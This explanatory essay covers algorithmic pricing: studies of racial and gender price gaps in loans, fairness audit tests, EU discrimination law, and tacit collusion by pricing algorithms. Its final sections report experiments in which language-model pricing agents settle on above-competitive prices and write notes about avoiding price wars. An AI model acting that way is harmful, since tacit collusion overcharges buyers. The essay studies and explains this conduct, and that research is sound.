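The study's earlier working paper reported larger gaps. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) estimated that minority borrowers paid 7.9 basis points more on purchase loans and 3.6 more on refinancing, at a total cost of $765 million a year. They also found that fintech lenders' rate gaps were more than a third smaller, but the published version supports this only for some FHA loans. Much as in the invented example, they found no discrimination in fintech lenders' approvals, although the same lenders charged minority borrowers more. They suggested that the software might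 be setting higher rates where lenders faced little competition.

However, an interest rate is only part of a mortgage's price. US borrowers can usually pay upfront for "discount points", each costing 1 per cent of the loan, to get a lower rate. They can also accept a higher rate in return for a credit towards their closing costs. Suppose the borrower at 6.3 per cent received a $3,500 credit. If she moved within three years, she would pay less overall than a borrower at 6.0 per cent with no credit, but if she kept the loan for thirty years, she would pay much more.

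*Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (Bhutta and Hizmo, 2020) uses data on both interest rates and upfront charges for FHA-insured purchase loans from 2014 and 2015. On average, Black borrowers' rates were 8 basis points higher than white borrowers' rates, and Hispanic borrowers' were 10 higher. Among borrowers with similar credit scores who used the same lender in the same area and week, the gaps shrank to 2 or 3 basis points. Black and Hispanic borrowers also paid less upfront, which offset the remaining gaps. At any given rate, lenders offered all groups virtually the same points or credits, and other fees did not differ between groups.

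Bhutta and Hizmo object that Bartlett and colleagues had no data on points and so could not establish discrimination. The objection is strong for FHA loans, but minority borrowers could still have been harmed in other ways. Lenders earned about $130 more on a loan to a Black borrower, because they kept part of the extra value of a high-rate loan instead of passing it all on as credits. Bhutta and Hizmo could not rule out that loan officers steered minority borrowers towards high-rate loans, though they thought it more likely that these borrowers lacked cash for upfront costs. Their main results also compare only customers of the same lender, so they leave out any harm from minority borrowers using more expensive lenders. The gap in lenders' revenue was larger when they compared customers across lenders.

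Gillis also cites Willen and Zhang, who argue that Bhutta and Hizmo did not properly account for differences in the menus of rates and points offered to borrowers. Points also do not offset higher rates in every market. National Mortgage News reports in *FDIC study finds minorities pay thousands more to refinance* that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid about 6 basis points more on conventional purchase loans, and also paid more in discount points. They received more in credits, but total costs were still $1,583 higher for Black borrowers and $1,725 higher for Hispanic borrowers. On FHA loans, the differences were $541 and $26, respectively.

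The evidence for a small gap in mortgage prices is therefore stronger than the evidence for any single explanation of it. Gaps can be larger for other types of loan. Gillis cites a study of car loans in which minority borrowers paid 70 basis points more than others with similar creditworthiness.

### When the software misjudges risk

A lender can unintentionally overcharge a group when its software overestimates that group's risk. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) tests for this in 79,251 three-year personal loans that a US fintech platform made in 2019. Software approved and priced every loan without human involvement and without using race or gender.

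Coots and colleagues compared profits on loans to different groups. If a lender prices risk accurately, loans to each group should earn about the same return, because the higher interest from a riskier group makes up for its defaults. A higher return from one group suggests that the lender charged that group too much for its risk.

Loans to women returned 9.1 per cent a year and loans to men 8.3 per cent, so women appear to have been overcharged. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 per cent, against 8.3 to 8.8 per cent for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Black borrowers therefore got a better deal relative to their risk than the other groups. An auditor looking only at interest rates could easily miss this.

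Two innocent explanations, the lender's caution about risk and borrowers' shopping around, do not seem to account for these gaps. The lender did demand higher returns on riskier loans, but men and Black borrowers were among the riskiest groups, so loans to them should have been more profitable, not less. To check whether men and Black borrowers were better at shopping around, Coots and colleagues used a second set of 125,345 applications to estimate what would have happened if every approved applicant had taken the first offer. They found similar gaps.

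The most likely cause was the platform's risk model. The platform would not share its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues built a model from the same data. Their model overestimated how often women would default and underestimated how often Black borrowers would. The platform's interest rates fitted this pattern: among borrowers who paid the same rate, women defaulted less often than men, and Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers.

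Adding race and gender to the model corrected the errors, but fair-lending law forbids lenders from using them. The correction would also lower Black borrowers' approval rate by 3 percentage points and raise their average interest rate by 0.8 points. Women's approval rate would rise by 1.5 points, and their average interest rate would hardly change. People who want equal prices for equal risk would favour the correction, but those who want to narrow racial gaps in credit would probably oppose it.

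Coots and colleagues had to guess race from surnames and addresses, and gender from first names, which may have led them to understate the gaps. They studied one lender, though they cite research that found similar errors in ordinary credit scores. Their method can also miss discrimination in approvals, just as a check of approvals can miss discrimination in terms. If a lender refused minority applicants at random and priced the remaining loans fairly, profits would look the same for every group.

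Some have argued that price gaps unrelated to risk could count as disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but the CFPB has since rejected such claims in its 2026 rule. The Fair Housing Act covers housing, so it is unlikely to help a woman who overpaid for an ordinary personal loan.

### Is profit a good enough reason?

Where disparate-impact law applies, showing a gap in prices is only the first step. The lender can then defend the policy that caused the gap by giving a business justification, and the borrower can reply that a less discriminatory policy would have served the same purpose. Gillis argues that the business justification step works badly for prices based on willingness to pay.

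Charging people according to what they are willing to pay can be especially harmful in lending. In many markets the people willing to pay most are rich, but in credit they are often short of cash, know little about loans or live where few lenders operate. Minority borrowers are more likely to be in these positions, partly because of past discrimination. A higher rate also makes default more likely, since it leaves the borrower with less money each month. This may not deter the lender, which has often sold the loan and its risk to someone else.

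Whether the law forbids these prices depends on whether profit can justify them or only credit risk can. Coots and colleagues argue that only credit risk can, citing a 2008 decision in which a federal court in Massachusetts refused to accept "market forces" as a defence. Gillis thinks the question is unsettled. Some settlements with car dealers banned personalised mark-ups altogether, while others let dealers cut a rate to match a rival's offer if they kept a record of it.

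Gillis's main objection to both readings is that once a court has decided which reasons count, the size of the gap doesn't affect whether a reason is good enough. She proposes that courts and regulators weigh the size of the gap against the legitimacy of the pricing method. In an invented example, one lender cuts its rate for any customer who brings in a better offer, and minority borrowers, who bring in slightly fewer offers, pay $15 a year more on average. Another lender uses software to find borrowers likely to be confused by loan terms and charges them more, which costs minority borrowers $900 a year on average.

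| | Only risk is a justification | Profit is a justification | Gillis's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching rivals' offers, $15 gap | Illegal | Legal | Probably legal |
| Targeting confused borrowers, $900 gap | Illegal | Legal | Probably illegal |

Gillis gives several reasons to treat the two lenders differently. Price matching depends on information that customers volunteer and rewards them for shopping around, which can make the market more competitive. Software that predicts confusion does neither. She also considers advertised pricing policies more acceptable than hidden ones because borrowers can respond to them.

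She would apply some of the same scrutiny to risk-based prices. Suppose a lender adopts a new model that predicts default slightly better but raises women's rates sharply. Under the current approach, that gain in accuracy can justify the whole increase.

Weighing harm creates uncertainty. A lender may not know how large a gap a new pricing formula will produce, or whether a court will think the formula's benefits justify it. Gillis accepts this, but replies that regulators already expect lenders to test their prices for such gaps. She also suspects that judges consider the size of a gap in practice, whatever the doctrine requires. Her reply is reasonable for a large bank with a compliance department, but less so for a small lender.

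Gillis thinks the laws against unfair, deceptive or abusive practices could accommodate her approach, since the test for unfairness already involves weighing injuries against benefits. The FTC first used its unfairness power against discriminatory pricing in a 2022 case against Passport, a car dealership group. One commissioner dissented, arguing that the FTC Act is not an anti-discrimination statute. When the CFPB announced that it would use its own unfairness power similarly, business groups sued.

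### Tests that turn a score into a yes or no

Some fairness tests discard the differences that matter in a graded decision. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary of the results. If a tool scores candidates, the auditor finds the median score of all candidates and calculates the share of each group above it. The auditor then divides each share by the highest group's share, as in the four-fifths test. The law sets no pass mark, but 0.8 is the obvious benchmark.

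Suppose a tool scores ten candidates from each of two groups.

| | Top five candidates | Other five candidates | Share above the median of 50 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90 each | 45 each | 50% | 67.5 |
| Group B | 55 each | 10 each | 50% | 32.5 |

The ratio is exactly 1, although group A's average score is more than double group B's. If the employer interviews everyone who scores above 50, the groups do equally well. If it interviews only those who score above 80, it will interview five people from group A and none from group B. If it uses the scores to set starting pay, at $40,000 plus $200 a point, group A will earn $7,000 a year more on average.

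The city's first draft of the audit rules compared average scores, which would have given a ratio of 0.48 and revealed the gap. But a ratio of averages is also flawed, because the vendor could raise it to 0.87 by adding 200 points to everybody's score, which wouldn't change anyone's rank or the result of the median test.

In *Fair Regression* (2019), Agarwal, Dudík and Wu propose two fairness measures for outputs that vary by degree. Statistical parity requires the share of each group above a threshold to be close to the share of all candidates above it, at every possible threshold. The hiring tool meets this condition at 50 but fails it at 80, where the shares are 50 per cent for group A, none for group B and 25 per cent overall. Bounded group loss limits the average prediction error for each group.

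Neither measure is enough to establish what a fair price is. Under statistical parity, a gap in interest rates would be unfair even if it matched a real difference in risk. Bounded group loss allows for real differences, but it limits the size of errors regardless of their direction. A lender whose model slightly overestimated most women's risk could stay within the limit and still overcharge women as a group.

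Colorado's insurance regulator has drafted a test for racial discrimination that checks prices separately from approvals. A 2021 state law forbids insurers from using outside consumer data and algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate, for example by race. Under a September 2023 draft regulation, life insurers would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates and premiums per $1,000 of cover between racial groups. A statistically significant gap of at least 5 percentage points in approvals, or 5 per cent in premiums, would require further testing to find the cause. The rules the regulator adopted in 2023 and 2025 require insurers to govern and document their models but do not include these comparisons.

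A test like this could catch an insurer that accepts everyone and overcharges one group, but the result could depend on how the regulator measured the price. In the mortgage example, the second group's interest rate is 5 per cent higher than the first group's, while its monthly payment is only 3 per cent higher. A 5 per cent threshold would catch the gap if the regulator compared interest rates but miss it if the regulator compared monthly payments.

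### A 20 per cent mark-up under European law

EU law on ethnic discrimination has no minimum threshold for harm. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law*, considers an online bookshop that sets prices by location to increase its profits. People in streets where most residents are Roma pay 20 per cent more on average, though the shop never intended this. Something similar has happened in the US, where the tutoring company Princeton Review's prices varied by area and were higher in neighbourhoods with many residents of Asian descent.

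The bookshop's prices could be indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral practice puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. The shop's intentions are irrelevant. So is the size of the mark-up, because the EU Court of Justice held in 2015 that "no particular degree of seriousness is required". That case concerned a Bulgarian electricity company that had put its meters six metres up in mainly Roma districts, too high for customers to read, and at 1.7 metres elsewhere. The woman who complained was not Roma, but the Court held that the law could still protect her.

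This is a much lower bar than the GDPR's requirement of a legal or similarly significant effect. A Roma customer would not have to show that the price kept her from buying the book, or even that the extra cost mattered much to her.

She would have to find out about it, though, and even if she discovered that someone else had paid less, she would not know that Roma customers generally pay more. If she presents facts that make discrimination likely, the shop has to prove that it did not discriminate. But the best evidence would be statistics on prices across neighbourhoods, which she would struggle to get.

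The shop could still argue that its prices were justified. Zuiderveen Borgesius thinks a court might accept profit as a legitimate aim, since EU law protects the freedom to run a business. The Court relied on that freedom in a 2017 case about an employee's headscarf, when it accepted an employer's wish to appear neutral to customers as a legitimate aim. The shop would also have to show that its pricing was appropriate and necessary to its aim, and the Court interprets justifications strictly. This test leaves more room to weigh harm than the US business justification does, but it shares a weakness Gillis concedes in her own proposal. In later lecture slides, Zuiderveen Borgesius calls the ban on indirect discrimination "nuanced, but vague".

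Discrimination law also protects only certain characteristics, and poverty is often not among them. In 2012 researchers found a US online store that charged rural customers more than people in big cities, apparently because rural customers had few other shops nearby. Rural customers were also poorer on average. If a European store did the same, being poor or living far from a town would not be enough for its customers to challenge the prices as discrimination.

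## How can pricing algorithms keep prices high without an agreement?

Tests for discrimination cannot detect a price that is too high for everyone. Sellers can keep prices that high without an agreement, through tacit collusion, if each expects a price cut to set off a price war. Economists explained how human managers could do this long before software set prices. The newer question is whether pricing algorithms can come to collude this way on their own.

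### Why a seller might not undercut its rival

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. If both charge the competitive price, each makes a profit of $100 a week. If both charge a higher price, each makes $150. A station that undercuts the higher price takes many of the other's customers and makes $190 that week. The other station then drops to the competitive price, and each makes $100 a week.

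Undercutting brings in an extra $40 once and costs $50 in every later week. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much weight the station gives to future profit, meaning what a dollar of profit next week is worth to it today. Holding the price is at least as profitable as cheating if:

weight on future profit ≥ (cheating profit − collusive profit) ÷ (cheating profit − competitive profit)

For the petrol stations, the minimum weight is (190 − 150) ÷ (190 − 100) = 40/90, or 0.44. At a weight of 0.9, the lost $50s are worth $450 today, far more than the $40 gain from cheating. At 0.4 they are worth only $33, so the station cheats. The formula assumes that the price war never ends. If it lasted one week, the cheater would lose a single $50, and the weight would have to be at least 0.8 to prevent cheating.

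A business that borrows at 10 per cent a year gives next week's profit a weight of about 0.998, so most businesses are patient enough. Coordination is harder, because the stations have to arrive at a high price without talking, and each has to believe that the other would respond to a cut. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the theory establishes which prices sellers could sustain, but not which ones they will reach. The competitive price is always one of the prices they could sustain.

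Software can make undercutting a rival less attractive. If a station's program checks and matches its rival's price every few minutes, the rival gets a few minutes of extra sales from a price cut instead of a week.

### How Q-learning works

Much of the research on whether algorithms learn to collude uses Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The software keeps a table with a row for each situation, such as the prices both sellers charged last time, and a column for each price it could charge now. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit, present and future, from charging that price in that situation. After every round, the software updates the cell it has just used:

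new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + weight on future profit × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate, α, determines how much one new experience counts against everything the software has learned before.

Suppose one of the petrol stations uses this software with a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight on future profit of 0.9. Holding the high price is worth $1,500 in total, and a permanent price war is worth $1,000. The software wrongly estimates that undercutting is worth $1,600, so it undercuts. It earns $190 and triggers a price war, so the amount in brackets is 190 + 0.9 × 1,000 = $1,090. The estimate falls to 0.9 × 1,600 + 0.1 × 1,090 = $1,549. After two more attempts the estimate is about $1,462, which is less than $1,500, so the software stops undercutting even though nobody has told it that rivals retaliate.

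The software must sometimes try prices that look unprofitable, because otherwise it would never correct a profit estimate that was too low. In a common version, it picks prices at random at first, then does so less and less often.

The example assumes that the rival always reacts the same way. If both stations use learning software, each is learning about a rival that keeps changing, and no general mathematical result guarantees that they will settle on anything. Researchers therefore run simulations to see what happens.

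### Two algorithms in a simulated market

The best-known simulation is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020). Two sellers with equal costs sold similar products. Each could choose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price, which is what a single owner of both businesses would charge. Each algorithm remembered both prices from the previous round, so its table had 3,375 cells. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed.

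They measured the results with an index of profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 if the sellers earn what they would at the competitive price and 1 if they earn as much as a monopolist. If the monopoly profit for the petrol stations were $150, an index of 0.85 would mean that each made $142.50 a week.

The average index was between 0.70 and 0.90 for every combination of settings. It was 0.85 in the combination that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, and it fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. It also fell below 0.60 when a competitor entered and left the market at random.

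With mid-range settings, the algorithms needed 850,000 rounds on average before their behaviour stopped changing, which would take 97 years if sellers changed prices once an hour. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) conclude that Q-learning can find collusive strategies only on timescales too long to matter to a real business.

Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but point out that profits began to rise long before the algorithms settled, and that a business could train its software in a simulation before using it. To test this, they paired trained algorithms with new partners. The profit gain dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, so most of what the algorithms had learned was specific to their old partner. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original time, which could still mean years at one price change an hour. Faster learning methods exist,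 and some of them also learn to collude.

Den Boer and colleagues' other main objection is that the two sellers were too alike. Both used the same algorithm with the same settings and list of prices, and started at the same moment, although a different pricing rule would have earned more. Den Boer and colleagues argue that real competitors would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to match one another so closely. Similarly, in Carissimo's (2025) model, where each business chooses its algorithm's settings to suit itself, highly collusive prices would require the designers to collude over the settings.

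This objection is convincing for businesses that build their own software but weaker for those that buy it, since two customers of the same supplier could get the same algorithm and settings without discussing them.

The outcome also depends on details of the market, such as how many prices sellers can choose from. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Klein, 2021), Q-learning sellers that took turns setting prices learned to collude when they had few options. With more options, their prices increasingly moved in cycles instead, but stayed above the competitive level.

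Other learning methods often compete. Bichler and colleagues tested seven standard methods in pairs, in a market where products were identical and the cheaper seller got every customer. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had ended close to the competitive price. But when neither method used the rival's prices to learn, prices typically took about 600,000 rounds to get that close. Algorithms that eventually compete can therefore charge buyers too much for a long time first. Sellers that use language models can behave quite differently.

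### Punishment, or a failure to learn?

The algorithms might have kept prices high because they had learned to collude, or only because they had not learned that undercutting is profitable. To find out which, Calvano and colleagues waited until the algorithms had settled, forced one to cut its price for a single round, and then let both set their own prices again.

When one algorithm was forced to cut its price, the other cut its own in the next round, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In one common case, both algorithms had been charging 1.78, and the second dropped its price to about 1.54 whether the forced cut had been large or small. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the forced cut lost money for the algorithm that made it.

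When the forced price cut was small, both sellers priced even lower in the next round. This makes sense as punishment but is hard to explain as prices drifting back to their earlier level. The algorithms also priced fairly competitively when future profit carried too little weight for punishment to work. With a weight of only 0.35, the profit gain was 0.16, and much of that could have come from the limited list of prices.

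None of the algorithms learned to punish a price cut forever. Each occasionally tried a random price during training, so an endless price war would soon have started by accident.

Other researchers have produced high prices where collusion is impossible. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes used Q-learning algorithms that had no memory of past prices and so could not punish a rival for undercutting, yet prices stayed well above cost. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, trace this to the way the algorithms explored. Their profit estimates all started far too high. Each algorithm tried a price, earned less than estimated and moved on to another, but stopped exploring once its estimates matched its profits. It could therefore abandon a low price that had done badly early on, even if that price would now win every customer.

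Calvano and colleagues repeated the test in a market where the product cost 1 to supply and buyers would pay up to 2. Algorithms that started with inflated estimates again settled on prices well above cost. Algorithms that explored at random almost always ended at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost.

Buyers pay too much under either result, but Calvano and colleagues call the first one spurious collusion and expect businesses to drop software that makes such large mistakes. Businesses may keep it, though, because a manager can see that profits have risen since the business installed the software but not the extra profit it could have made by undercutting.

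### High prices without punishment

Prices can also stay above the competitive level without any seller making a mistake or punishing a rival, for example when sellers change prices at different speeds. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from five online retailers. Some retailers could change prices hourly and others only daily or weekly, and the faster ones tended to charge less for the same medicines. In their model, such differences in speed raise prices for everyone.

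In a small example, two sellers have no costs. Each sells 28 units, minus one for every dollar of its own price, plus two thirds of a unit for every dollar of its rival's price. In the second row, one seller sets its price for the week, and the other uses software that responds within minutes.

| | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's profit | Fast seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
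| Both set prices at the same time | $21 | $21 | $441 | $441 |
| One responds to the other | $24 | $22 | $448 | $484 |

If the slow seller cut its price from $24 to $21, the fast seller would cut its own from $22 to $21. The slow seller would win few customers this way, so it keeps its price at $24. The fast seller would match the cut because $21 is its most profitable response to a price of $21, not to punish the slow seller. The slow seller also has no reason to buy equally fast software, since it would then earn $441 instead of $448.

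Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) describe another way in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*. The first seller uses a "no-regret" algorithm, which over time earns nearly as much as the best single price would have. This is a common and apparently harmless goal for learning software. The second seller then chooses whatever pricing is most profitable against that algorithm. The paper proves that prices end up close to monopoly levels, even if the second seller's prices never respond to what the first seller does.

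Suppose two sellers with no costs compete for one customer a day, who will pay up to $10 and buys from the cheaper seller. Prices are in whole dollars. Ordinary competition would push the price down to $1 or $2. Instead, the second seller tosses a coin each morning and charges $5 for heads and $10 for tails. The first seller's algorithm could win the customer every day by charging $4. But it learns that charging $9 wins the customer half the time and earns $4.50 a day on average, so it settles on $9. The second seller earns an average of $2.50 a day, and the customer pays an average of $7.

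Neither seller threatens the other in this example. The coin flip does not depend on the first seller's prices, and the first seller's algorithm only searches for its most profitable price, so an investigator would find no punishments in either program.

The result depends on the second seller deliberately exploiting a rival that keeps learning in a predictable way. Two no-regret algorithms that learn side by side can end up at competitive prices, as many of Bichler and colleagues' pairings did.

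### German petrol stations

The main field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), which studied petrol stations in Germany. Stations there must report every price change to a public register in real time, and trade publications indicate that AI pricing software became widely available to them in 2017.

No public record shows which stations adopted the software, so Assad, Clark and colleagues inferred adoption from how prices behaved. In the 2021 version of their paper, they looked for sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if its sharpest shifts in at least two of these measures came within four weeks of each other. About 30 per cent of stations qualified, most of them in mid-2017.

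Comparing stations that adopted the software with those that didn't could mislead, because a good manager might both buy the software and make more money even without it. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted whether each station would adopt from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a station is more likely to adopt if its brand's head office helps with the cost or training.

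They then compared margins, the difference between the pump price and the wholesale price.

| | Change in margin after adoption |
|---|---|
| Only station in its postcode | No significant change |
| Station with competitors in its postcode | 0.9 cents a litre more |
| Two-station area, one adopts | No change |
| Two-station area, both adopt | 3.2 cents a litre more, or about 38% |

In two-station areas where both stations adopted pricing software, pump prices rose by about 4 cents per litre, which adds €2 to the cost of a 50-litre tank. At stations without competitors, adoption lowered the highest prices. Software that only predicted demand better should have helped those stations too, so the pattern suggests that the software weakened competition.

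Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. Assad and colleagues take the delay as a sign that the algorithms were learning to collude. Stations in these areas also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. A rival has little to gain from cutting its price if it expects the other station to match the cut immediately.

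The delay fits the simulations less well than it seems to. Software that changed prices hourly would have had 8,760 rounds in a year, about a hundredth of what Calvano and colleagues' algorithms needed. If the stations' software did learn to collude, it must have learned much faster or had some training beforehand. People could also have caused the delay, for instance if managers took a year to trust the software enough to stop overriding it.

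Another weakness of the method for identifying adopters is that a quick response to rivals was one of the signs of adoption, so it's not surprising that adopters responded quickly to price cuts. The absence of a similar change for price increases is more informative. Brands may also have changed their pricing strategy when they introduced the software. If so, the comparison between brands would attribute the effects of both changes to the software.

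The estimates have changed as the research developed. In a 2020 draft, Assad and her co-authors put the increase at 28 per cent in two-station areas where both stations had adopted. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the co-authors, describe a later version that used four signs of adoption and classed only about 20 per cent of stations as adopters. In that version, margins rose by almost 40 per cent in areas with two or three stations where all had adopted. The marketing institute MSI (2024), announcing a talk by Ershov, gives 30 per cent. All of these figures are large, and every version found an increase only where all the competing stations had adopted.

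If this was collusion, it is also unclear what kind. Clark and Ershov acknowledge that they cannot see which software competing stations used. According to Harrington (2024), many German stations adopted a program from a single developer, a2i Systems. Two stations with the same supplier might raise prices because the supplier's program coordinates them, rather than because two independent algorithms learn to avoid a price war. Brown and MacKay's explanation seems a poor fit, since a difference in speed should have raised prices when only one station adopted the software, and Assad and colleagues found no change in that case.

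### Do personal prices make collusion harder?

So far, each seller has charged everyone the same price. Personal prices change the profits that determine whether collusion can last. This happens, for example, if the petrol stations can send discounts to individual drivers. The figures in this example are again invented.

| | Cheating profit | Collusive profit | Competitive profit | Weight on future profit needed |
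|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price for everyone | $190 | $150 | $100 | 0.44 |
| A cheater can target its rival's customers | $210 | $150 | $100 | 0.55 |
| Price wars are also fiercer | $210 | $150 | $70 | 0.43 |
| Colluding stations also personalise | $230 | $170 | $70 | 0.38 |

Targeting makes cheating more tempting, and so collusion harder, because a station can offer discounts to its rival's customers while its own regulars still pay full price. But Rhodes and Zhou's work suggests that competing sellers often earn less with personalised prices, so a price war would hurt more and sellers would have a stronger reason to avoid one. If the stations personalise prices while colluding, they can also charge each driver closer to the most she would pay, so they have more to lose if the collusion breaks down.

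Which effect is larger can depend on how good the data are. In a model by Peiseler, Rasch and Shekhar (2022), sellers receive imperfect predictions of what each customer prefers. Improving poor predictions makes collusion easier to sustain up to a point, after which further improvement makes it harder. Banning personalized prices could therefore help prevent collusion while predictions are poor, but help sellers collude once predictions are accurate.

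Miklós-Thal and Tucker, in work cited by Assad and colleagues, found that better predictions of market-wide demand could make collusion possible in some markets but give sellers new reasons to cheat in others. For example, a seller that can predict an unusually busy week knows when undercutting its rivals would be most profitable.

Personal prices can also make it harder for sellers to catch a cheat. A station can read its rival's price from a sign across the road, but it cannot see a coupon on a driver's phone. If the station took two weeks to notice instead of one, the cheater would collect the extra $40 twice, and the weight needed in the original example would rise from 0.44 to 0.67. If the station never noticed, it could not punish the cheater.

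Publishing prices can therefore help both shoppers and colluding sellers. Germany set up its petrol price register in 2013 partly because regulators worried about tacit collusion, and drivers can use it to find the cheapest station nearby. Clark and Ershov point out that the register also gives pricing algorithms data to learn from and a perfect view of their rivals' prices.

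## What happens when language models set competing prices?

In most experiments, AI agents that compete as sellers charge more than the competitive price, and they reach those prices far faster than Q-learning software does. Their language models have already been trained on huge amounts of text, so a business can use one without first training it on its own market. The business states its goal in ordinary words instead of a formula. Because a language model retains nothing between requests, researchers save the plans it writes and include them in the next round's prompt.

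### GPT-4 in a market with two sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, ran the experiment that most later studies build on. They used the market from Calvano and colleagues' main simulation, in which two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 to supply. The competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price is $1.92. In each of 300 rounds, each seller's AI agent received its earlier notes, both sellers' past prices, and its own past sales and profits, then wrote new notes and set a price. The researchers did not tell the agents how sales depended on prices or that the rival was also an AI agent, and they never suggested avoiding competition.

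They tested five models as the only seller in a market and chose GPT-4 because no other model found the most profitable price. They then gave it two versions of the instructions, both of which made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore different prices. The "profit wording" added that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The "sales wording" pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more.

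Both wordings led to prices above the competitive level over 21 runs each. With the sales wording, the price averaged $1.69 in the final 50 rounds, 15 per cent above the competitive price. With the profit wording, prices were significantly higher and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price. The sellers' profits came close to the monopoly level.

The sales wording seems unlikely to have lowered prices by giving the agents new information. Fish and colleagues asked agents with each wording, before the agents had seen any data, whether undercutting a competitor would typically increase the amount sold. All 40 answers were yes. A business could choose either wording without thinking about its competitors.

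In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit wording. The average price was $1.79, and profits were about 0.43 on the index Calvano and colleagues used, where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit. That is lower than GPT-4's near-monopoly profits and Q-learning's 0.85. But at one price change an hour, 300 rounds would take less than two weeks, compared with 97 years for the Q-learning software.

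Other models have responded differently to the same instructions. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.1. The profit wording again led to higher prices than the sales wording, but only about 5 per cent of its runs ended above the monopoly price, and the average with the sales wording was below the competitive price. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) includes a small pilot with the newer GPT-6-Luna and the profit wording. In three of five markets, both sellers' prices settled within 23 rounds at between about $1.70 and $2.32. In the other two, prices stayed above the monopoly level.

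### Markets with four sellers and several models

Real competitors may buy their software from different companies. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this situation with the cheapest models from four providers: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each market had four sellers and ran for 200 rounds, and Lee repeated each of 11 combinations 20 times. With four sellers, the competitive price falls to $1.33 and the monopoly price rises to $2.05.

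| Sellers | Average price | Profit index | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | $1.91 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | $2.29 | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | $1.51 | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | $2.62 | −0.15 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 0.92 | 20 of 20 |
| One of each | $1.41 | 0.02 | 5 of 20 |

Profit is a poor measure of harm to buyers, as the GPT result shows. The GPT sellers earned less than competitive profits because their prices drifted so high that many customers bought nothing. An investigator who looked only at profits might conclude that the market was competitive, although buyers were paying almost twice the competitive price. Something similar happened in four of the Gemini runs, where prices soon settled at $3.00, the price at which every Gemini agent had opened. Each seller in those runs earned less than half the competitive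 profit, while the agents described a stable cooperative equilibrium in their notes.

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some mixtures looked much better or worse for buyers than the same models did separately, but with seven mixtures to compare, none of those differences is statistically reliable.

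In mixed markets, the agents that kept prices high earned less than those that undercut them slightly. DeepSeek agents earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. When Fish and colleagues paired the two wordings, the agent with the sales wording similarly charged less and earned more. Sellers who chose their software by earnings might all choose DeepSeek, and prices were fairly low in a market with only DeepSeek agents.

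### Why don't the agents undercut each other?

One explanation, based on the agents' notes, is that they avoid price cuts to avoid price wars. In Fish and colleagues' main experiment, only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the plans mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one.

Fish and colleagues tested whether the agent's notes affect the prices it sets. They rewound each run to an early round, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it set the price again. Over 3,024 trials, the new prices were about 4 cents higher on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes each time, but that can't explain why the two kinds of sentences moved prices in opposite directions.

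The notes affect prices, but the 4-cent effect is small compared with the 45-cent gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The agents also punished price cuts only mildly. When a rival cut its price by 10 cents, agents given the profit wording cut theirs by about 1 cent in the next round, and agents given the sales wording cut theirs by about a fifth of a cent. The Q-learning algorithms had responded much more sharply.

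Lee's results cast further doubt on punishment as the main explanation. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini agents cut their price after only 22 per cent of new undercuts, and Claude agents after 18 per cent. If three sellers charged the monopoly price and the fourth dropped to $1.50, the fourth would earn about 70 per cent more that round. Many of these high prices therefore look more like missed opportunities for a profitable cut than responses to a credible threat. Price wars also came up in 53 per cent of DeepSeek's notes but only 4 per cent of Claude's, although Claude kept prices higher. DeepSeek agents may have mentioned them more often because they were in price wars at the time.

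### Which differences between sellers lower prices?

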